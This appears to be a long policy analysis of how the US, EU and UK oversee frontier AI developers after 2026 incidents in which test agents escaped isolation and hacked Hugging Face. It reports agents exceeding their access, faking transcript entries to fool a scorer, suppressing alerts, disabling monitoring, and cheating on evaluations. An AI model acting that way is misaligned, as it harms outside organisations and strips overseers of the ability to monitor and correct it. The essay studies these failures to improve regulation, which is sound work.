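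Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK points out that the company reported these cases, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Losing control of an agent could mean that it visited a forbidden website, or that it carried out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Before drawing conclusions from the number, an overseer would need a definition of losing control, a description of each case, and the number of test runs in which the cases occurred.

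The state says it asked for such details and did not get them. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If that is right, the attorney general, who has legal powers, received less information than the three invited researchers, who had none. Engler's 2023 plan relied on subpoenas to get agencies the records they needed, but the California case suggests that a subpoena may only start an argument over what the company has to hand over.

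OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge every major AI lab had identified, and that the company would keep working constructively with Bonta's office.

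NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. That counts against the suggestion that OpenAI is uniquely careless, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI withheld information from the state. OpenAI's technical report is unusually detailed about one incident, but the dispute is largely about the others.

The complaint and OpenAI's technical report also differ on how the company found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to the technical report, OpenAI's own alarm came first, on 19 July, and Hugging Face helped connect it to the attack the next day. METR did not check the report's account because doing so was outside its remit.

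### Why a developer may not know what its agents did

OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but the company had focused it more on agents its staff used for coding than on training and tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans at length, but OpenAI made the assessment itself, after it had already studied the attack.

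The volume of records was another obstacle. The part of the package service that held the main message board contained about 20 million files and folders, and many of the transcripts METR reviewed were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). No one would go through that many records until someone at OpenAI suspected a problem.

Some of the records were also false. Agents researched ways to alter their transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained a fake entry showing a different command from the one the agent had run. These were small experiments and easy to spot. METR saw no sign that agents had altered their records more thoroughly, but could not rule it out. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint also cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company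 had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring.

OpenAI had trouble keeping track of which models were running. By 23 July, its staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family, but they later found another checkpoint from that family, which they shut down on 29 July.

### What an incident report should contain

A short notice that an AI agent has accessed another company's systems lets the victim change its passwords. An overseer trying to prevent the next incident needs more than that:

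- the model and checkpoint, whether it was a released product, and which related models are still running
- the task, the tools the agents had, and the safeguards that were off
- separate dates for the first access, the first warning, the discovery and each notice
- who found the problem, and what happened to earlier warnings
- whose systems the agents reached, and what they took or changed
- which records the company has, how it selected them, and whether the agents could have altered them
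- how many runs took place and how many went wrong
- what the company has changed, and how someone else could test the change

Some of this won't be available on the first day. A company could send a brief notice at once, then fill in the rest as it learns more and mark the changes. Otherwise it has a reason to wait until its investigation is complete, while other possible victims hear nothing.

OpenAI's August report covers much of the list for Hugging Face, and its account of the missed warnings is probably the most useful part. Alarms went off on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both, but the company also needed clearer rules about when to stop a test and whom to tell. An overseer who knew only about the break-in might conclude that OpenAI just needed better alarms.

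Current reporting duties can miss incidents like these. California's SB 53, as passed in 2025, requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only in some circumstances and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a company and copies its code might meet neither test. EU law may leave a similar gap, because its reporting duties might not cover models that a company uses only internally.

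A reporting duty that applies only after serious harm would also leave out near misses. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's responders saw agents using the package service to communicate and to get into other parts of the network. There was still time to act, but such a duty would not have required OpenAI to report what they saw.

On 16 September OpenAI published its own framework for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters. The principle is sensible, but the company can revise it and still decides what to look for. Reuters also reports that AI companies have often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after outside researchers found them.

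If companies had to report every alarm, one running tens of thousands of agents could overwhelm a small agency with trivial alerts. It would make more sense to require a report whenever an agent crosses a boundary it was told to respect, gains access it was not given, or interferes with monitoring, even if nobody outside the company is harmed. An overseer could then request the full records in a few cases to check whether the company's reports were fair.

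### Would testing the final model have caught it?

Apollo Research argues that testing the final model before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. The facts mostly support this argument. Around 95% of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a regulator that examines products before they go on sale would not have received it. The attack also happened during testing, so a rule that simply required more tests could have led to more runs in the same faulty environment.

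GPT-5.6 Sol is a partial exception, because OpenAI did release it, and its cheating in METR's tests was a warning about its tendencies. But a regulator could not have learned from those tests that Sol would encounter hundreds of copies of another model on a message board and help them attack a company.

A test of the commercial product might even have been reassuring. After the attack, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks systems outside its assignment during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the tools and instructions from OpenAI's commercial coding product could cut that rate to less than 1% of its original level. Customers benefit from this reduction, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running without those instructions.

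The research model's training may also have mattered. OpenAI notes that it trained the model while agents had the earlier message board and unintended internet access. The model may have learned then to look for such openings. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked this, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. An outside tester with only the finished model would have trouble finding out whether it had.

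Apollo's argument is weaker as a claim that no test could have helped. OpenAI could have tested the environment by having agents try to escape it before launching tens of thousands of them. It could also have tested the research model in large groups, on systems not connected to anything real. The most practical chance was probably the alarm of 27 June, which gave the company two weeks to find and cut off the message board's users.

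When one of its most serious alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A regulator could check compliance by asking for the alert log and comparing the times, without testing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have since agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and those evaluators could make the same check.

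## European Union: strong legal powers and a small technical staff

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models itself, and order changes. The unit responsible for the most capable models has roughly 40 people. The Croatian news site tportal calls it the world's first permanent body for enforcing binding rules on those models.

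The Commission had to decide whether these developers were complying with the EU's AI Act, and what to do about OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. It needed to know how the companies isolated their tests, who outside the companies checked their models, and how many incidents there had been. By November it had received written answers and some incident reports, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission still had no overall view.

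### Who oversees what

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems built with them. The Commission's AI Office supervises model developers, the systems they build with their own models, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers those used by EU institutions, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

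Two authorities can therefore share oversight of one product. If a company uses another developer's model in software that sorts job applications, a national authority supervises the software and the AI Office supervises the model. If a developer sells a chatbot that runs on its own model, the AI Office supervises both.

The Act classes software that filters job applicants as high-risk. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, explains that the Act doesn't require a public authority to approve such systems, whereas the FDA does approve medical devices. The Act follows the EU's usual method for product safety. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider will have to show that its system meets requirements on matters such as accuracy, human oversight and cybersecurity, then sign a declaration and attach the CE mark, which is also used on toys and electrical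 appliances. For some products, a private certifier called a notified body has to check the provider's work.

A notified body does delegated work, like the Boeing unit that checked aircraft for the FAA, but it is separate from the manufacturer. To certify a product that runs on a general-purpose model, it would need to know how the model behaves. The Act requires the model's developer to describe the model's capabilities and limits to businesses that build on it, so the notified body may get this information second-hand. If the developer updates the model but the description isn't updated in time, the notified body could be checking an old version, as some of Boeing's representatives did with MCAS.

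### From a request to a recall

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out how the AI Office can investigate a general-purpose model and act on its findings. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the main steps. If the Office suspected that a developer's safeguards against hacking were weak, the steps could work as follows.

1. Under Article 91, the Office asks for documents. Its letter has to give the legal basis and purpose, list the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. It can ask for anything it needs to check compliance, but its officials have to know what to ask for.
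2. Under Article 92, the Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient. It then needs testers who can get the most out of the model and can tell when it recognises a test.
3. Under Article 93, the Office can order the developer to fix the problem. If it has a serious and substantiated suspicion of systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, it can demand more safeguards or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It needs evidence good enough to defend that order against the company's lawyers.

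The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request, gives misleading answers or obstructs an evaluation. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers are much stronger than those of METR or AISI, which depend on the developer's cooperation. But the Office needs enough expertise to make full use of them. An official who can't tell a thorough evaluation from a shallow one may accept the company's documents at the first step and never reach the second.

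Mondaq also describes powers to inspect premises and interview people, but these come from Article 75a and apply to AI systems the Office supervises, not to models. The Office can ask for documents on a developer's security, internal deployment and incident history, but the company's staff decide which files answer the request.

### What the code of practice makes developers disclose

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but has to show another way that it meets them.

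The code has three chapters, which correspond to duties in the Act.

- The transparency chapter covers technical documentation and the information that developers give to businesses using their models.
- The copyright chapter covers how developers respect authors' rights. The Act also requires them to publish a summary of the material they used for training.
- The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Their developers have to test the models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers they run on.

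*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) points out that the code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them define what is relevant and how to describe it. For example, developers must justify the level of risk they accept, but they have a lot of freedom over how much justification to give, so a company can meet the requirements while disclosing little.

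### A unit of about 36

Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Press counts of the unit, known as A3, are slightly lower, at 36 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*) and 37 (tportal, citing Politico). In July, KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but that number is so close to the size of A3 that it may refer to the same team.

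The AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that about 35 people at the Office work on the most capable models, and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that the job will probably need more than 150. The Office has sent safety questions to about ten companies, so it has three or four of these staff for each company and would have about 15 for each if it employed 150.

The FAA office that supervised Boeing had two technical staff for each aircraft family, while A3 has three or four people per company. But the FAA had established standards to apply, and about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit did checks on its behalf. A3 has to develop many of its methods as it goes. The European Central Bank's review of banks' models, which are far better understood than AI models, took about five years even with around 100 people.

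Hiring is slow, largely because the EU's pay scales are rigid and AI companies pay much more. Jimmy Farrell, a policy specialist at Pour Demain, told Politico that the Commission needs to offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct channels of communication.

A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience and a long career in EU telecoms policy, but no direct experience in AI safety. The head of a unit can learn to judge a technical argument without running the tests himself, but he needs colleagues who can run them. Simon Möller, who leads the AI safety work, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had worked on safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined in early 2025 and has since left. The Commission doesn't publish the names of most junior officials, so it's hard to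 judge the rest of the team from these few careers.

The Office also gets help from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Most of them work in academia (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*), and they serve for two years. If they think a model is dangerous, a simple majority can send the Office an alert, which allows the Office to request documents, evaluate the model and ask for measures (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*).

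The panel has held several meetings, including a special one on 9 October about loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring models. It first met in person on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Experts with other jobs can tell officials what to ask and where a test might fail, but they don't replace full-time evaluators, who are more likely to have time to read thousands of transcripts.

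Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, advises the Office on testing and evaluation as its lead scientific adviser. The Office has also opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI companies can report possible violations. Its small staff can use these reports to learn, with little effort, which documents to request.

### The information requests

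The Commission first heard about the summer's attacks informally. On 31 July, its officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic and that both companies had briefed them, according to The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The public saw little of this. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, had complained that Europe's response to the first attack was "silence".

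The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. That date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that was a Saturday.

| Sent | Recipients | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Late August | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | Security, testing by outside experts, monitoring of models in use |
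| Late August | About 20 companies | Copyright policy and training data |
| 6 November | OpenAI and Anthropic | How many incidents, which of them in Europe, and which models |

Virkkunen gave the figures for August in an interview reported in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. According to Mondaq, more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, but other reports give more than 30 as the total for both sets. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that some developers got no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. On 9 October, Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, as Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported.

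The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company doesn't have to answer a simple request, though the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. Mondaq describes stricter rules for general-purpose models, under which the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring a request, so a developer would be unwise to treat the letter as optional.

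*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of the safety questions was whether models run in environments they can't break out of. The Office also sent guidance on how outside evaluation should work and how long it should take. The guidance could be as useful as the questions. Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra, and a developer that wants to give testers so little time would now have to explain why.

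On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent information requests. Readers may take "investigating" to mean a more advanced stage than the Commission had reached. In November, Virkkunen still described information requests as the first step and a formal investigation as a possible later one.

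The questions the Commission sent on 6 November were the first that Virkkunen described as specifically about the incidents. It sent them 108 days after OpenAI had publicly explained the Hugging Face attack. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission was "analysing" the answers to its earlier questions, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*.

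### Reports without an overall view

Virkkunen told the same journalists that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the Act requires. But she said that the Commission had no overall view of what had happened and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

The last point fits what happened at OpenAI, which took nine days to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Stricter reporting rules would help only where a company has noticed an incident but isn't sure the law covers it.

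The Commission's new questions should help it build an overall view. But the answers, like California's count of more than 80 incidents, will mean little unless both companies use the same definition of an incident and say how many test runs they carried out.

### Does the Act reach a model that is still in testing?

The Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The agents escaped during tests, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never planned to sell.

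The lawyers read the Act as applying to models on the market, with an exemption for research that puts testing out of the Commission's reach. OpenAI's research model was not for sale, so the company would have had no duty under the Act to assess the model's risks or report what it did. Under this reading, a developer could run a dangerous model for months without supervision as long as the model wasn't released.

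Punto Informatico reported that a Commission official gave the press the other reading. The official said the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Virkkunen has argued more broadly that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

The Commission may have trouble with this argument because a model that escapes a test has not been put on sale. The argument would also mean that an escape could impose legal duties on the developer of a research model, including duties it should have carried out beforehand. On the other hand, it would be odd if the Act covered a model that harms people after its release but exempted the same model because it escaped before release.

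Neither reading would let the Commission apply the rules to a test that stays contained. Even if the Commission won the legal argument, it might be able to act only after an escape. Under its reading, the Act might not have applied to OpenAI's alarm of 27 June, two weeks before the attack.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran a few of the agents, may give the Commission an easier case because OpenAI did release it. The Commission could ask what Sol's behaviour in the attack means for the version that customers use, without proving that the Act covers a research model. The Commission's broad reading of the Act could lead to its first legal clashes with the companies, according to Punto Informatico.

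### What national authorities can check

National authorities supervise a wide range of products, from hiring software to medical tools, and many lack staff who can test them. Two studies of regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of new systems, give some evidence of this.

The 2026 study *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* reports that authorities have limited or no technical expertise in AI assessment, depending on the country. The research team, based in Luxembourg, is informed because it assesses AI systems for industry partners. But it didn't survey authorities across the EU, so its account doesn't establish how many have this problem or how badly.

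The study also gives an example of why test results need interpretation. A system that recognises objects with 99% accuracy may be good enough for a security camera that sends alerts, but not for a car that has to spot pedestrians. An authority given the 99% figure also needs to know what kinds of errors the system makes and what happens when it makes them. Technical staff can identify the errors, but assessing their consequences requires someone who knows how the product is used.

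Ahern, a law professor at Trinity College Dublin, studied how member states were preparing their sandboxes as of June 2025 and identified capacity as one of the main challenges. She also notes that the Act expects member states to help innovators, explain the rules, supervise companies and punish violations. An official who has spent months helping a company through a sandbox may find it awkward to penalise the company later.

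Many member states already know how to run a sandbox, which is somewhat encouraging. Ahern counts 19 of the 27 with one for financial technology in 2024. But a sandbox takes a lot of staff time and directly helps only the companies in it. She also finds little research on whether sandboxes work. Financial supervisors were testing products in a field they already knew, whereas an AI sandbox may have to handle products as different as hiring tools and medical devices.

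Both studies warn that companies may choose the country with the least demanding sandbox. If the weakest authorities also have the least expertise, the systems that are hardest to assess could end up with the officials least able to do it. Ahern argues that the Commission needs to coordinate the national sandboxes.

National authorities can ask the scientific panel for support, but only through the AI Office, according to the panel's rules on EUR-Lex. Its 60 experts therefore have to serve both the AI Office and authorities in 27 countries. A shared team of full-time testers would probably help a small country more than another advisory body would.

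### Making developers explain their choices

Martino Lena proposes a way for the AI Office to learn more from developers without prescribing how they test. The Office would publish a list of the points in a model's life cycle where developers must make a judgement that science alone can't settle. At each point, the developer would state what it chose and why. The Office could then compare companies and question those whose answers stood out.

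One of her examples is how OpenAI scored GPT-6 Astra's refusals to do dangerous tasks in capability tests. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating the model's abilities but avoids missing a dangerous ability. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and refuses 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as successes, 40% if they count as failures, and 50% if the tester leaves them out. An official comparing two companies' scores needs to know which method each used.

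She also cites OpenAI's decision to release Astra even though the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. The company treated Astra's alignment as the main safeguard. More testing could show how much harder monitoring had become, but somebody still had to decide how much added difficulty was acceptable.

The proposal would cost little, and it resembles the way bank supervisors compare different banks' estimates for the same borrower. Like that method, it would miss a mistake that every company makes. Companies could also respond with polished paragraphs that explain very little. The Office could reduce this problem by asking for numbers, such as the test score under each way of counting refusals. Martino Lena would put the scheme in the next version of the code of practice, so it would not cover companies that don't sign the code.

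### Hungary's proposal for EU teams inside laboratories

Hungary wants the EU to send its own experts into AI companies. Its proposed Frontier AI Safety Team would join developers as they build and test models, assess the risks, and slow or stop work on any model it considers too dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argues that voluntary commitments to admit outside evaluators, like those of Anthropic and OpenAI, are not enough.

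In a paper in October, Hungary asked for evaluators with security clearance and a network of national contact points for cases in which a developer loses control of a model, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which cites Politico. Companies would have to accept the evaluators under the plan, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Finland and Estonia have separately called for an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

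An EU team inside a company could learn what documents leave out, such as which models are running, whether a test environment is really isolated, and what happened after an alarm. It could also have asked about OpenAI's message board before the attack on Hugging Face. But bank examiners were on site at JPMorgan and still missed the London Whale trades because they were examining other things. An EU team would need enough time and expertise to follow up on things that the company considered minor.

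Staffing would be difficult, since placing two experts at each of ten developers would take 20 people, more than half of A3's staff. The legal basis is also doubtful, because the Commission says it doesn't apply the Act during testing, which is when Hungary wants the team present. The EU would probably need new legislation or an international agreement, and Tanács has called for an agreement.

Most of the leading developers are also American or Chinese. The EU can make access to its market conditional on cooperation, but giving a team the power to stop work in California would be a much bigger demand than requesting documents. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, has already warned that the US administration may treat enforcement of the existing Act as an attack on American commercial interests.

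The contact points would be a sensible place to start, since they need few specialists and no access to a laboratory. The EU could then place evaluators at a few companies, with the right to see incident records and test environments. The power to halt development should wait until the EU has people who can judge when to use it and rules that specify what would trigger it.

### Cyberattacks are not the only risk

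The summer's incidents have drawn the Commission's attention to hacking and loss of control. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, warns it against spending all its enforcement resources on these two risks. She told Dagens PS that the Commission shouldn't choose what to supervise based on headlines.

The Act also covers risks from chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, harmful manipulation, and threats to fundamental rights. An office whose technical staff come largely from cybersecurity will find some of these harder to recognise. Manipulation by a chatbot doesn't set off an alarm in another company's network, as a cyberattack can, and a job applicant rejected by a biased system may never find out why.

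Lazaro Cabrera is right that a regulator can focus on the wrong things, as the FAA did when it certified the 737 MAX. But the Commission hasn't looked only at cybersecurity, since about two-thirds of its August requests concerned copyright and training data. Virkkunen said in October that the risks at present were mainly in cybersecurity, and by then AI agents had broken into several organisations.

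With a staff of about 36, the Office has to put some risks first. It could still ask every developer of an advanced model how they test for manipulation and discrimination, and have the scientific panel examine a few of the answers each year. That would take far less work than a full evaluation, and officials would at least learn which companies had no answer.

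## United Kingdom: an expert institute without powers and regulators without experts

Britain has the staff that the European Union is short of, but hardly any of the EU's strong legal powers over AI developers. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical specialists testing the most advanced models, but it can't make a developer hand over a model or change one. Existing regulators hold the legal powers. At least 13 of them have some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and none is dedicated to it.

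Each regulator has to decide whether a company's use of AI breaks the law it enforces, such as data protection or discrimination law. It needs to know how the company uses its AI system, which it can usually find out by asking. It may also need to know how the underlying model behaves, which the company may not know. AISI might know, but there is no guarantee that the regulator will find out.

### The institute and its voluntary agreements

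AISI is a research organisation inside a government department. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to a Bloomberg column in Mint. Its technical staff came from AI safety organisations, universities and companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and many took a pay cut to join. Britain has therefore partly solved the hiring problem that holds back the EU's AI Office.

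The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that major developers, under voluntary agreements, give AISI access to models before release so that it can assess their capabilities and risks. AISI evidently has some freedom to publish its findings, since it has publicly named GPT-6 Astra in describing the model's unrequested attacks on simulated targets. The newspaper doesn't say whether AISI needs a developer's permission to publish, or whether it may pass unpublished results to a regulator. AISI's staff also work under strict non-disclosure agreements, so a tester who finds a flaw that matters to hospitals may not be free to phone the hospitals' regulators, much as Boeing's procedures discouraged its representatives from phoning the FAA.

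The agreements are also fragile. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the United States had reviewed them. That month AISI published a letter stating that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* treats this as the end of an American block, though ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely.

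Whatever happened in September, AISI had no legal right to demand access to the models. Narayan admitted that a country using someone else's technology can't assume its access is permanent. On the day of his announcement, he told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026) that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks, though it still relies on them to give AISI access.

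AISI's remit leaves out some of what regulators need. When the government renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it announced that AISI would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*). The announcement lists the Home Office, military scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) among AISI's partners, but not the equality or data protection regulators.

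### Following one finding towards the banks

In December 2025 AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report. It found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete without human help was doubling about every eight months. AISI presented the report as evidence for decision-makers and avoided calling it policy recommendations, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

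ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026. On 30 November AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its two directors briefed the prime minister on the growing risks. Burnham cited the letter before a parliamentary committee the same day. So there is a public record that AISI's work on these risks reached the head of government.

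The record doesn't show the finding reaching a bank supervisor. The Bank of England, which supervises British banks, had warned about frontier AI models the week before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* mentions both warnings but doesn't connect them. The Bank's staff may well have read AISI's public report or heard about the finding from the NCSC.

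Even then, somebody would have to work out what the finding means for a bank. Suppose the Bank gives lenders two years to improve their defences. If the length of hacking tasks that AI systems can complete doubles every eight months, it grows 8-fold in that time, but if it doubles every five months, it grows about 28-fold. A deadline that looked reasonable in December could therefore look too slow by February. But longer tasks don't translate directly into more break-ins or bigger losses, so the supervisor also needs to know how banks defend themselves, which AISI's figure doesn't measure.

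The best-documented link between AISI and a regulator is with Ofcom, which regulates broadcasting, telecoms and online safety. Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026 that Ofcom dealt directly with AISI, mainly on harms to society (*Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). He said this was very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over the models themselves. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, mentioned "regular conversations" between AISI and a forum of regulators. Neither official named a finding that AISI had passed on or a decision that AISI had changed.

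### What three regulators told Parliament

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law in Great Britain, was the worst off. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, told the committee that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. It expected a small increase for the coming year. She described the freeze as a 35% cut over ten years. If that cut is entirely due to inflation, the EHRC would need about £26 million to match its original budget. AISI's annual budget is nearly four times the EHRC's.

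The EHRC has taken on extra work since 2012, including gender pay gap reporting. The government had promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before its spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with the EHRC. She thought the EHRC had adequate powers to investigate discrimination but lacked the capacity to use them.

Ofcom was much better staffed. Breeze said it had about 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning, which is more than the EU has in its whole AI safety unit. But Ofcom estimates that the online safety law covers around 150,000 services, so its experts have a lot of work besides studying frontier models. Breeze considered the pace of change Ofcom's biggest challenge.

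Malcolm gave no staff numbers for the ICO. He said it was about to gain powers to compel witnesses and to order a technical report from an outside expert at the company's expense. Such reports would let the ICO use expertise it doesn't have.

None of the three regulators can approve or block an AI product before launch. A company planning high-risk use of personal data must consult the ICO, but the ICO has no veto. Ofcom also has trouble with products that Parliament didn't anticipate. The Online Safety Act covers platforms where users share content, search services and pornography sites, and Breeze said AI chatbots and image generators don't fit neatly into it.

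### The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum

Four regulators share what they know through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). Ofcom, the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, set it up in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined later. Each regulator contributes what it knows about its own field, and joint teams work on subjects that concern several of them, such as how companies use algorithms.

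The forum's work on AI includes an AI and Digital Hub, which helps companies understand their obligations, and a call for evidence on AI agents that gathered industry's views for all four regulators at once. It also did a one-off project on fairness in AI with the EHRC, which isn't a member. Breeze thought four members was about right, since coordination gets harder as more join. That is a fair point, but limiting the forum to four leaves the regulators for medicine and equality outside its regular meetings.

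Meta's UK launch of Muse, a personal AI agent, in November 2026 was a good test of the forum. The CMA reminded companies that their marketing and contract terms must be fair and that customers must be able to control how much an agent can do. It also said Meta had changed Muse's terms to make them fairer. The ICO, the FCA and Ofcom published their own statements as part of joint work through the forum, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

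A customer reading four sets of contract terms wouldn't have got Meta to make that change. But the CMA could find what was wrong with the terms by reading them, without testing the model. It also asked the public to report problems with AI agents, which should help it notice failures that Meta's own tests missed. Pooling knowledge works well for things that at least one member can find out, but regular meetings won't help if none of the four knows whether an agent will hack its way around an obstacle.

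### The case for sector regulators, and for a single one

Some of the worst mistakes have little to do with the model. Stephenson described how the tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, the person had not left permanently. The travel data were misleading because, for example, some people had come home over the land border from Ireland and others had never taken their flight. An expert in neural networks could test the software for weeks without noticing these problems with the travel data.

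This is a good argument for leaving AI to regulators who know the field. Lord Harper, a Conservative former minister, made a similar case to the House of Lords in June (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He wanted existing regulators to adopt common principles and opposed a single AI regulator. Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026) warn in *AI & Human Rights*, a law firm's briefing, that a central body might not understand how differently a hospital and a solicitor use AI. In 2023, Engler had the same worry about a new American agency.

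Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the human rights committee, compared AI to medicines. She said that drug companies do enormous good and can do great damage, and that no developed country would go without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that it depends on whether AI is more like a medicine or more like electricity, which governments regulate mainly through the sectors that use it.

The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug company seeks approval to treat a particular illness, while a general-purpose model has no particular use. But it suggests that a body that approves AI models could work alongside the regulators that oversee their use. In Britain, one body decides whether a drug can go on sale and others oversee the doctors and hospitals that use it, and both kinds of oversight are accepted as necessary.

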